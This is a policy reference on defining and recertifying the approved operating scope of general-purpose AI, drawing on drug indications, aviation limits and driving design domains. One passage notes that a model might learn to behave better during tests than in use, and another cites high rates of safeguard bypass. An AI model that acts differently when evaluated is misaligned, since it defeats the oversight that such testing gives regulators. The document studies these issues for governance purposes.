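# Defining the operating scope of general-purpose AI for recertification

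## What an approved operating scope is

An approved operating scope is the stated conditions of use for which a regulator has assessed and approved a product. A prescription drug's label, for example, states which disease the drug treats and in which patients, and an airliner's flight manual includes the maximum speed at which the crew may fly it. Frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, generally come with nothing comparable. Their developers sell them for almost any task, and the same model may redraft a lease and repair a company's payroll software. Developers do publish lists of forbidden uses, but no assessor has tested all the uses that those lists leave open.

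A stated scope matters most after approval. When a manufacturer wants to sell a drug for a second disease, the existing approval does not cover that use, and the manufacturer has to provide new evidence. If an AI model has no stated scope, a regulator has no comparable point at which to require new evidence. Customers can move from asking the model questions to letting it run their accounts without any step counting as a departure from what was approved. Whether a general-purpose model could have a scope definite enough that going beyond it would trigger a new assessment depends partly on how scopes work in the fields that already use them.

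### Indications, limitations and design domains

An indication is the condition and patient group for which a regulator has approved a drug. In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the injection Wegovy for MASH, a serious liver disease, in adults with moderate to advanced liver scarring. The agency had already approved Wegovy for obesity and for lowering the risk of heart attacks in people at high risk. The new indication excludes patients whose scarring has reached cirrhosis and applies only alongside a reduced-calorie diet and more physical activity, according to *Wegovy® approved by FDA for the treatment of adults with noncirrhotic MASH* (2025), an announcement by the manufacturer, Novo Nordisk.

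The aviation equivalent is an operating limitation, a bound such as a maximum speed or weight within which the authorities have certified an aircraft to fly. The US standards for large aeroplanes, listed in eCFR's *Operating Limitations and Information*, cover speeds, weight, centre of gravity, minimum crew, kinds of operation, air temperature and altitude. One limit is the maximum operating limit speed, which Transport Canada defines as a speed that pilots may not deliberately exceed in climb, cruise or descent. The matching US rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Operating limitations*, makes an exception only for higher speeds authorised for flight testing or pilot training.

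The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from automated driving and means the conditions in which engineers designed an automated system to work properly. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reprints the standard definition, which mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. The robotaxi company Waymo has a broad ODD in California. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all road types, speed limits, hours, rain and fog within mapped areas, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The first global rules for driverless vehicles use the same idea. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported their adoption in June 2026. Under the draft that Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarised, manufacturers describe the ODD by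 area, road, weather, lighting and traffic.

An indication limits what a product is used for and on whom, while an aircraft's speed limit applies whatever the flight is for. Some aircraft limits also depend on purpose. US rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, confine "restricted category" aircraft to the special purpose for which the authorities certificated them, which is close to an indication. A scope for an AI model could likewise combine limits on use and users with limits on tools, autonomy or computing power. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf proposed one such combination by adapting the ODD to general AI models.

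### The three jobs of a scope statement

A scope statement, the written form of an operating scope, first states what the evidence covers. *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling* (2018), a draft FDA guidance document, explains that under US regulations an indication normally needs substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. The indication need not match the patients in those studies exactly. If a trial enrolled adults of a certain age range, and nothing suggests that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective in older or younger adults, the label should say "in adults". If the drug helped only trial patients with a particular genetic marker, FDA may approve it only for patients with that marker. Evidence from adults does not usually support an indication for children, who may metabolise a drug differently, face different risks and need different doses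 even after correction for weight.

In medicine, the approved scope reflects a judgement about how widely results apply, based on knowledge of the disease and the body. Aviation rules can tie the scope more directly to demonstrated results. For large helicopters, the US rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, caps the maximum weight at the highest weight at which the applicant has shown compliance with each structural and flight requirement.

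The statement also determines what use is permitted. An aircraft's limitations bind whoever flies it, whereas a drug's indications mainly bind the company that sells it. Under FAA's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* (2022), nobody may operate a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in its approved manual. Both fields also prevent other text from blurring the approved part. Drug manufacturers may not imply an extra indication elsewhere on the label, according to the FDA guidance, and aircraft manufacturers must keep the approved parts of a flight manual clearly distinct from the unapproved parts under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating limitations* (2014).

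Finally, a scope statement determines which changes need new evidence. A second company release, Novo Nordisk's *Wegovy Granted Accelerated Approval in the US for the Treatment of MASH* (2025), records that Wegovy's liver indication required a supplemental application and a trial. They were required because the disease was new, even though the injection was the same one already on sale.

The same mechanism limits where driverless cars can operate. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), California requires a manufacturer to file an amended application and get the motor vehicle department's approval before it expands the area where its cars operate. Waymo's most recent amendment covered both new territory and a new vehicle, so a change of setting and a change of product went through the same approval process.

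A change that takes a system outside its scope statement is an expansion, even if the product itself has not changed. Recertification is the new assessment and approval that an expansion or other material change requires.

### Terms for AI models

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform a wide range of tasks, whereas a narrower one might only read X-rays or filter spam. Strictly, the model is only the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that training produces. The system is the model together with its prompts, tools, safeguards and interface, and customers interact with the system. The provider develops and supplies a model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions is a deployer.

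Much can change after the provider has finished the model. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes or run in several copies. Inference compute is the computing used to run a model rather than train it, and more of it can let a model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Unlike scaffolding and extra inference compute, it changes the model's weights.

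The comparison with drugs starts to weaken here. For Wegovy's new indication, the question was whether the same injection worked against another disease. But a deployer that adds scaffolding to a model may change what the product can do, without the provider's help and perhaps in an afternoon. A scope statement that named only uses, or only the model's version, would not capture that change.

Level 5 in automated driving is the category for a system that could drive anywhere. The international standard for describing ODDs treats such a system's ODD as unlimited, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. A model sold for any task is in a similar position. Because an unlimited scope excludes no use, no new use can count as an expansion, and only a change to the product could prompt a new assessment.

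### Four tests for a proposed limit

It is easy to write a limit down and much harder to write one that does any work. The rest of this reference therefore applies four tests to each proposed limit:

- Is it bounded: can one tell inside from outside?
- Is it evidenced: do the tests of the system cover what is inside?
- Is it observable: can someone see a user or system crossing it?
- Is it enforceable: can someone stop the crossing?

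The set is this reference's own framing, and no regulator uses it in this form, but safety engineering has similar concepts. In its guidance on autonomous vehicles in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the University of York asks developers to show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver.

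Even careful scope statements vary in how well they are bounded. When the state's motor vehicle department licensed the Mercedes-Benz system Drive Pilot, the announcement by the California DMV (2023) limited it to highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour. A camera and a speedometer can settle those. The same announcement excluded "heavy rain" and any weather found to affect the system's performance, and the second of these comes near to saying that the system may operate wherever it operates well. (Mercedes-Benz has since paused Drive Pilot, as Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.)

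An operating scope is hard to define partly because its conditions interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the parameters and their ranges from the relations among them, such as how a safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility. It describes some of these relations as almost impossible to define in advance and treats every ODD as an approximation. If that holds for runways and roads, a scope defined as "legal advice" or "routine office work" will probably be an even rougher approximation.

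To meet the second test, a provider must do more than run some tests. The California DMV (2025) proposed a rule that would require car makers to drive at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended ODD, so that the miles do not all come from its easiest conditions. But even well-spread testing can support only limited confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of airliners, where engineers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a system runs for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testing alone would therefore have to run for around a billion hours, or some 115,000 years, to support that target.

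Aircraft avoid this problem because engineers understand how they work. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who already has good reason to think a system has no faults can expect a failure-free run to be followed by another about ten times as long. So 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could support the 100,000 hours that a small first fleet might fly in its first year, and each year's experience then supports the next. The method depends on near-complete understanding of the critical parts, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They warn that systems built on machine learning may not justify the tenfold extrapolation. A scope for an AI model would therefore have to rely more on direct testing of what it covers, which is a reason to keep it narrow.

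Observing whether a system stays within its limits is different from enforcing them. An airspeed indicator shows the crew when they are about to exceed the speed limit, but the limit is a rule that a pilot can break. Waymo enforces its limits partly through the design of its cars, which it says can bring themselves to what engineers call a minimal risk condition when they meet conditions outside their operating parameters. With AI models, even observation may be hard, because a provider may see the requests that reach its servers but not what the deployer's software does with the answers.

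A limit can pass some of the tests and fail others. For example, a scope statement might allow a model to work unattended for up to eight hours. That limit would be well bounded, because elapsed time is easy to measure, and the provider could observe and enforce it on its own servers. It would still fail for lack of evidence if every evaluation run had lasted only twenty minutes.

### Scopes that leak

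Drugs and aircraft are also sometimes used outside their approved scopes. Before approval, a company must show that its drug is safe and effective for its intended uses, as FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains to patients. After approval, doctors may lawfully prescribe the drug for other uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2019) attributes this to the FDA's role, which is to regulate the product and traditionally not the practice of medicine. More than half of cancer drug use is off-label. Off-label prescribing can be reasonable and often reflects expert practice that has moved ahead of the label, but the doctor then lacks approved information on dose or interactions for that use.

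Aviation is stricter but still allows exceptions. Under a regulation reprinted by the pilots' association AOPA, a pilot in command may break the operating rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and must then send the authorities a written report if they ask for one.

It would therefore be unfair to reject an operating scope for AI models because some people would use the models outside it. It is fairer to compare how medicine and aviation handle such use. A doctor or pilot who departs from the approved conditions is trained, licensed and answerable for that decision. Where doctors commonly prescribe a drug for an unapproved purpose that carries a clinically significant risk, the FDA may also require a specific warning on the label without approving that use. Many people who put a general-purpose model to a new use hold no comparable licence, and they may not know that it was tested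 for something else.

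## What would be certified and what counts as an expansion

A scope statement has to apply to a particular thing, as Wegovy's indications apply to one injection and an airliner's speed limit applies to one aircraft design. Proposals for approving AI often don't define what would be approved. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called in October 2026 for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published in December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that could enable cyberattacks or help build weapons. To implement either proposal, a regulator would have to decide whether its certificate covered a set of weights, a named version of a model, a whole system or one deployment of that system.

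### Four things a certificate could cover

The weights are the easiest to identify exactly. A provider can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if even one number in the file changes. The evidence tied to the weights is about what the model could do no matter who uses it, such as whether it could help design a weapon. That evidence still matters if thieves copy the file.

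But much of what a deployer changes lies outside the weights. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents for definitions, and found the boundary between model and system unclear. They propose defining the model as only the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. Under that definition, a fine-tuning adapter (a small set of extra trained numbers attached to the original ones) is part of the model. The rest of the system includes the system prompt (its standing instructions), the documents it looks up, and the setting that controls how random its answers are. Safety filters may belong to either, depending on whether they contain trained parameters.

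A certificate for a model's weights would remain valid even if an app developer changed the system prompt or the safety constraints. Both mattered in a Chinese criminal case that Sun and colleagues discuss. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that its ability to write explicit text came from that model. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompt and configured the safety constraints.

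A model version is a product name, and the evidence for it is the test report that the provider publishes at release. But names do not refer to a fixed set of parts. OpenAI called its document for GPT-3 a "model card" and switched to "system card" with GPT-4, as Sun and colleagues note, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering in the product. One set of weights can also have two names. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable for general use and Mythos for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards lifted. On certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers Fable's users instead. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.1, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1* (Adorno, 2026).

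The 5.1 release is also a good argument for certifying systems. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the two products have identical weights, yet Anthropic's own results put them 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The safeguards against cyberattacks had interfered with unrelated tasks. A test score is therefore evidence about a system and may not hold for the same weights with different safeguards. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's own evaluations ran on the fallback model, so an assessor who examined only Fable's weights would have missed the component that failed.

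A certificate for a system would still not cover everything the deployer connects to it. Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools are part of the system. If they are not, a deployer could give an approved agent access to the company's bank account without changing the system, but if they are, every new tool creates a new system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in existing law. It concludes that rules in the EU, India, the US and China all cover the data and the model, and most cover the output, but none covers the agent stage, when a system acts.

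The narrowest option is to certify a single deployment, such as one hospital's use of a system to draft discharge letters. The evidence can come from a trial with the hospital's own staff and records. The certificate holder would notice most changes, but might miss gradual ones, such as doctors checking the drafts less carefully after a year without a serious mistake. The main drawback is that a popular model may have many thousands of deployments, each of which would need its own certificate and produce only a little evidence.

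To handle large numbers of copies, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design of an aircraft and its parts and a separate production certificate for making duplicates, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains. The paper also considers approving activities instead of products, with approval required before training, before the release of weights or before customers get access through the provider's servers. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases a detailed scheme for frontier AI on the type certificate. The comparison with aircraft suits weights, because every copy of a file is identical and a production certificate would have almost nothing to check. It suits systems much less well, because deployers routinely add their own instructions, data and tools, while airlines do not usually redesign the aircraft they buy.

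### Why approval works for drugs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out what a regulator needs before it can approve products this way. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. The power to refuse gives the regulator influence over how the firm tests.

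Several conditions make this workable for drugs. The product is a molecule, which the law helped to make identifiable by defining categories such as the "new molecular entity". The firms are generally well known, partly because drug development is expensive and companies need to claim patents. Regulators know most of the ways a drug can cause harm and can often attach probabilities to them. Liver damage, for example, has established measurements and statistics. Testing is hard to hide because any drug under study in the US needs the FDA's "investigational new drug" status, and trials involve hospitals and funders. Selling an unapproved medicine unnoticed is also hard when insurers pay only for recognised products. The number of firms is manageable, and doctors and other professionals help to enforce the rules.

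Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Carpenter and Ezell first argue that it is unclear when a "new" product exists that needs approval, because companies all along the distribution chain can modify a model in ways that alter its risks, for example by fine-tuning or scaffolding. Conversely, a newly trained model may be so similar to an old one that it should not count as new.

An unclear product also makes evidence harder to combine. When thousands of patients take the same molecule, the FDA can pool their experiences because they are comparable. A thousand incident reports about one AI model may come from systems with different prompts, tools and filters, so a regulator that certifies weights would have many reports that may not be comparable. Certifying deployments would give it comparable reports, but very few of them.

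The harms are also harder to measure. A regulator can name some of them but has no basis for estimating their probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn in training to behave better during tests than in use.

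US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while AI developers faced no similar oversight. Even the FDA struggles to oversee drugs once they are on sale. Within five years, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Enforcement is also difficult for AI because someone could steal an unreleased model and run it, whereas an abandoned drug is usually harmless. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin before deployment, perhaps with large training runs. Data centre operators might notice unreported runs because they need so much computing power, but more efficient training methods and laboratories in countries with weaker rules would make detection less reliable.

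Carpenter and Ezell state that none of this is an "impossibility result". The conditions might come to hold as testing improves, the industry changes or governments learn from lighter rules. American drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to block most medicines before sale. It added review before marketing in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell consider the two greatest obstacles to be enforcing tests and restrictions, and the lack of the large samples and well-defined risks on which drug approval depends. They do not include the difficulty of defining the product. That seems right, since legislators can settle a definition by choosing one, as they partly did for drugs, but they cannot create a reliable measure of catastrophic risk in the same way.

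### Upstream and downstream safety

Some safety specialists would assess the model itself, while others would assess how it is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls these upstream and downstream safety. Upstream work assesses what a model can do, regardless of its use, and relies mainly on tests and red teaming. Downstream work is traditional safety engineering, which starts from a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and traces the failures that could cause it.

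Their main example of why the setting matters is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory it would mainly endanger the workers who service it, so engineers might rely most on a way to switch off its autonomy before they start. The same robot would need separate approval for each place.

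Engineers sometimes assess a component without knowing where it will be used. A car industry standard calls such a component a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on such a case, an electric motor that manufacturers might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle or in several other arrangements. Covering all the possible uses proved more complex than analysing one specific design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so an assessor could not list them all, let alone analyse them.

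Downstream assessment also lets assessors interpret test results. McDermid and colleagues observe that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeeded in tens of percent of tests, while safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or fewer. Whether that success rate is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. For example, tricking a model into using rude language does little harm if the model only sorts a company's own invoices.

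But some risks are not specific to one use. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency could assess an AI system that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with risks outside its field. If the booking systems for trains, planes and ferries all relied on one model, they might fail together, and approving each system separately might not reveal that risk. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators handle these shared risks, as well as direct uses of general models, and pass on what they learn to the regulators of each industry.

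The division is also less sharp than it looks, because tests of a model on its own already assume something about its use. One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds concerns a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that in that case the model may be acting as a knowledge source open to the public. They propose linked safety arguments for the general-purpose model, any version trained for a specific purpose, and the whole system in its setting.

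The system is probably the most practical unit for a scope statement, because it is what testers can observe and where the safeguards are. Its exact weights would be recorded, and approval would require a separate assessment of the model, covering theft and shared failures. Each deployment would not need its own certificate as long as it stayed within the conditions in the scope statement.

### Why a narrower scope is not always safer

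The word "expansion" suggests that a wider scope contains a narrower one, and that approval for the wider scope also covers the narrower. Each dimension of a scope, such as users or tools, can be ranked in levels from low to high. Scope A contains scope B if A's level is at least as high as B's on every dimension. Approval of A covers every scope it contains only if narrowing a scope never raises the risk. If R is the risk at a given combination of levels, this means that R(B) ≤ R(A) whenever A contains B.

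User populations are a good test of that condition. Experts may misuse a model more effectively, because they can fill in missing steps and recognise a useful answer. Novices may rely on it more when it is wrong, because they cannot spot the mistake. As users become more skilled, the first risk rises and the second falls, so no single ranking of users from lower to higher risk works for both. Google DeepMind's thresholds for biological threats make a similar distinction. According to McDermid and colleagues' summary, the thresholds concern non-experts when the threat is known and experts when it is new.

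Approval for "anyone" also covers a system restricted to experts if the regulator approved it on its worst case, because the worst case among experts cannot be worse than the worst case among everyone. The approval may not cover that restriction if the regulator relied on an average. Suppose that one session in 1,000 leads to harm across the whole public, and that experts account for one session in 100 but half of the harm. If the provider then restricts the system to experts, one session in 20 leads to harm. The total amount of harm has halved, but the rate is 50 times higher. A regulator would have to state whether it had approved the total or the rate.

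One dimension of scope can also narrow while another widens. Mythos has fewer permitted users than Fable but also fewer safeguards, so neither product's scope contains the other's, and approving one would not determine whether to approve the other. Even a change that looks purely restrictive may add risk. A smaller computing budget could stop an agent halfway through moving a customer database, and an assistant that loses its search tool may answer from memory instead.

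A scope statement can deal with this by setting lower limits as well as upper ones, just as aircraft limitations specify a minimum crew. A change that takes the system below a lower limit then counts as an expansion, because it puts the system outside its scope statement, even though most people would call the change a restriction.

### The number of possible scopes

Even a coarse scheme produces many scopes. The invented example below covers a single use, such as writing software, and has five dimensions with four levels each.

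| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | One trained team | One company's staff | Vetted customers | Anyone |
| Tools | None | Read files | Change files and run code | Internet and live accounts |
| Autonomy | Approval of every step | Approval of every result | Hours unattended | No time limit |
| Scaffold and budget | One short answer | One copy, small budget | One copy, large budget | Many copies |
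| Tuning | None | By the provider | By the deployer, after review | By anyone |

Five dimensions with four levels each give 1,024 combinations. If each combination took a week to assess, a single team would need nearly 20 years, and a second use would double the work. If risk never rose as scope narrowed, the regulator could avoid most of that work. For example, approval at level 3 on every dimension would cover 243 combinations at once.

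But many changes would still not be simple expansions or restrictions. On any one dimension, 10 of the 16 ordered pairs of levels have a first level no higher than the second. Across five dimensions, that gives 100,000 ordered pairs of scopes in which the second contains the first, or 98,976 after excluding scopes paired with themselves. There are 523,776 ways to choose two different scopes, so one contains the other in about 19% of cases. In the other 81%, a deployer that switched scopes would go up on at least one dimension and down on at least one other.

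Testers could check fewer combinations without assuming that lower levels are always safer. If raising any one dimension while the others stay fixed either only increases risk or only decreases it, the worst combination must have every dimension at its highest or lowest level, which leaves only 32 to test. This shortcut fails if risk peaks at a middle level. For instance, a user with some training might know how to switch off an agent's confirmation requests but not understand why they mattered. In practice, a provider would apply only for the scopes it wanted to sell, just as a drug company does not test its product against every disease.

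An approved scope might then fit on half a page. The following invented statement is for a coding agent, and its budget is in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

- Use: writing, testing and repairing business software in one company's code repository, excluding software that controls vehicles, medical devices or industrial plant.
- Users: the company's own software engineers, who must be able to read the programming language in use.
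- Tools: reading and changing files in the repository and running tests in a sealed environment, with no access to the internet or to live customer systems.
- Autonomy: up to two hours of unattended work on each task, with an engineer's approval before any change enters the main code.
- Scaffold and token budget: the provider's standard scaffold, one copy at a time, and at most five million tokens for each task.
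- Tuning: none after approval, with the weights identified by their digital fingerprint.

If the company let its accountants use the agent to write their own programs, that would be an expansion, because the approval assumed that someone would check the agent's code and the accountants could not. It would be an expansion even though the weights would be unchanged and the accountants would probably be less able than the engineers to use the agent for an attack.

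## Defining the scope by intended use

The invented scope statement for a coding agent starts with a use, as a drug label does. Some specialists think use is the only basis for certifying AI. In their view, a regulator could approve a system for drafting discharge letters or checking invoices, but could not meaningfully approve a general-purpose model.

### The case for certifying use by use

The argument starts from the downstream view of safety, in which the probability and severity of a harm depend on the setting. A made-up court case does no harm in a novel, but a lawyer who cites one could lose a client's lawsuit.

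The next premise is that the uses of a general-purpose model have too little in common for one assessment to cover them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, compare such models with AI built for a single task. Systems that screen job applicants, borrowers or tenants all help someone make decisions about people. They raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, which one set of rules can address. A general-purpose model can do the same work, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and repair software. Those uses raise other concerns, such as unsuitable stories, leaked client information and security holes. The uses have little in common beyond the model's technical features, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for harm.

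General-purpose models are also harder to test. Someone who evaluates a single-task system knows what to measure, can limit the test to the inputs the system will receive, and can expect other evaluators to reproduce the result. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators of general-purpose models have none of these advantages. These evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores may be a poor guide to how well the model does a particular job. Prompts and fine-tuning can also make one model behave very differently on what looks like the same task, which makes the scores even less informative.

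Finally, approval requires evidence of benefit, and benefit depends on the purpose. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, convened former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to discuss what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The resulting memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, argues that regulators should evaluate safety and effectiveness together, because AI will always have some potential for harm that must be weighed against its benefits. In its view, FDA-style review translates most directly to applications. For base models, the general-purpose models underneath those applications, it describes "potentially intractable" problems, such as identifying every possible harm in advance. It suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks across a whole system, may be a better guide for base models. It also recommends documenting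 base models and their training data, because assessors of applications would need that information.

The AI Now Institute's full report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), makes the same case. It criticises rules that select models by the amount of computing used to train them, because the risks depend closely on where people deploy the models. Khlaaf, the main advocate of an operational design domain for general AI, took part in the discussion, so her position and AI Now's are not independent.

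These premises make a good case for certifying by use where the main danger is that a product does its job badly. They do not show that use is the only possible basis, because some serious risks come from deliberate misuse rather than from any intended use.

### Khlaaf's operating envelope

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that nobody could assess the risks of a general-purpose model without an operating envelope, which an operational design domain would provide, because the model has too many possible applications and therefore too many possible harms. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. She thinks evaluators should carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use, rather than assume that they must first learn to test a model for every conceivable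 task. Even a risk that appears in several uses needs assessing each time, because its causes and consequences may differ.

The aviation comparison shows that certification needs an operating envelope, but not that intended use has to define it, since most of an airliner's limits do not depend on the purpose of the flight.

Khlaaf's own envelope has five categories:

- Application: the field in which the system works, such as health, law or finance.
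- Users and agents: everyone with a role in the system, including its end users, the people who label its training data and the people whom the data describe.
- Vector: the route by which a hazard or attack could enter, such as the training data, the source code or the interface.
- Protected characteristics: traits such as race, age and disability, because many harms fall mostly on particular groups.
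- Assets: what an organisation could lose, including data, money and computing power.

Assessors choose an application, then work through the categories and their combinations, recording each hazard they find. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. The application is health, the vector is the training data and the characteristic is race. The classifier may miss cancers on darker skin, a hazard her template lists as critical in severity and probable in frequency. The team then proposes ways to reduce the risk, rates the hazard again and repeats the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

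The frequency rating is the difficult part. Khlaaf treats estimating likelihoods as an open problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Her categories are therefore better for finding hazards than for measuring them. Some would also work better as limits than others. A scope statement can restrict a system to one application, but assessors would mainly use protected characteristics to decide whose results to compare. The list dates from 2023, so it has little on how long an agent may work alone or which accounts it may change.

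### Reliability profiles for financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, fills in some of those details for banks and insurers. It proposes a standard document for AI agents, which can take actions such as changing records or sending messages. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. US banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk, and the proposal responds to that gap.

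Each profile makes a testable claim that one deployed agent works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary covers how much the agent does without a human, its operational design domain, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. Intended use is part of the operational design domain, along with the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses, including complaint handling, mortgage origination and insurance claims. They call the list preliminary and expect it to grow.

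One of their worked examples is an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering by retail customers. It may read case files, draft an account of the evidence and recommend an outcome, but an analyst must approve before anyone closes the case. The claim covers only rapid movement of funds and "structuring", in which someone splits up transactions to avoid reporting rules. It does not cover terrorist financing, sanctions evasion or laundering through trade. A use as broad as "detecting financial crime" would therefore be too vague for this kind of profile. The agent must never invent facts in its written account. If it does so in testing, the bank cannot issue the profile, however good the agent's average results are.

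Hsu and colleagues also expect the agent to recognise when a request or situation lies outside its assessed domain, and then to stop, refuse or pass the matter to a person. For instance, an agent that researches markets should refuse instructions about margin calls (demands that an investor provide more collateral). Testers would include tasks near and beyond the boundary, and the claim would fail if the agent carried on after leaving its domain.

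This requirement matters because a limit on use is otherwise hard to observe or enforce. A regulator can read in a scope statement that an agent is for market research, but cannot easily see what employees type into it. If the agent refuses requests outside its scope, the limit no longer depends entirely on those employees. But the agent may misjudge the boundary for the same reasons it makes other mistakes, so Hsu and colleagues add controls outside the model. For example, if the bank gives the agent no tool for moving money, the agent cannot move money even when it fails to refuse.

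A profile covers one deployment. A new use ordinarily voids it, as does a new model version that could change the behaviour the bank tested. In both worked examples, the profile also expires after a month. The bank BNY reports more than 125 live AI use cases, and if each were an agent with a one-month profile, it would need more than 1,500 renewals a year. The cheapest profiles, at the lowest level of assurance, rely only on the bank's own documents and settings, while higher levels require tests by the bank or an independent assessor. A bank could probably afford monthly renewals at the lowest level, but they would provide little evidence.

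Hsu and colleagues present the scheme as a basis for pilots, and nobody has yet shown that it predicts failures. They also do not know how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent's autonomy and actions. If reviewers often disagreed, a profile's limits would be less well defined than they look.

### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives legal force to intended use, which it calls "intended purpose". This is the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation help to establish it. A system generally counts as high-risk if its intended purpose is among the Act's listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Its provider must then meet stricter requirements and show that the system complies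 before putting it on the market. The Act doesn't rely on use alone, since it also sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

Under Article 25, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose legally becomes its provider. A change of purpose has this effect when it makes a system high-risk that was not high-risk before. For example, if a staffing agency bought a general-purpose assistant to write job advertisements and later used it to rank applicants, the agency would take on the provider's duties, even though nobody had altered the model or the software.

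This is close to treating a new use as an expansion, but it is weaker than recertification. For recruitment and most of the other listed areas, providers assess their own compliance and need no regulator's permission. The agency would also have to realise that it had become a provider, and a small firm might easily miss this.

The original provider must normally give the new provider information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that sell general-purpose assistants therefore have a reason to exclude high-risk uses in their terms. The exclusion does not stop the agency from ranking applicants with the assistant, and it may leave the agency responsible for a model that it did not train and cannot inspect. The exclusion would be less convincing if the provider's advertisements showed recruiters using the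 assistant to rank applicants, because advertisements are also evidence of intended purpose.

Making one party responsible does not settle who caused a harm. Wang and colleagues point out that product liability law usually distinguishes a component, such as a tyre, from the finished product, such as a car. Once a customer has fine-tuned a model or built it into a larger application, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly. Courts would have to reconstruct each modification and its effects, making cases longer and more expensive.

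### Unlisted uses and ignored warnings

One objection to certifying by use is that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Hsu and colleagues note that even in finance, each use can be subdivided by customer, data sensitivity, consequences of failure and jurisdiction. Just four customer groups and three jurisdictions would turn their 52 uses into 624.

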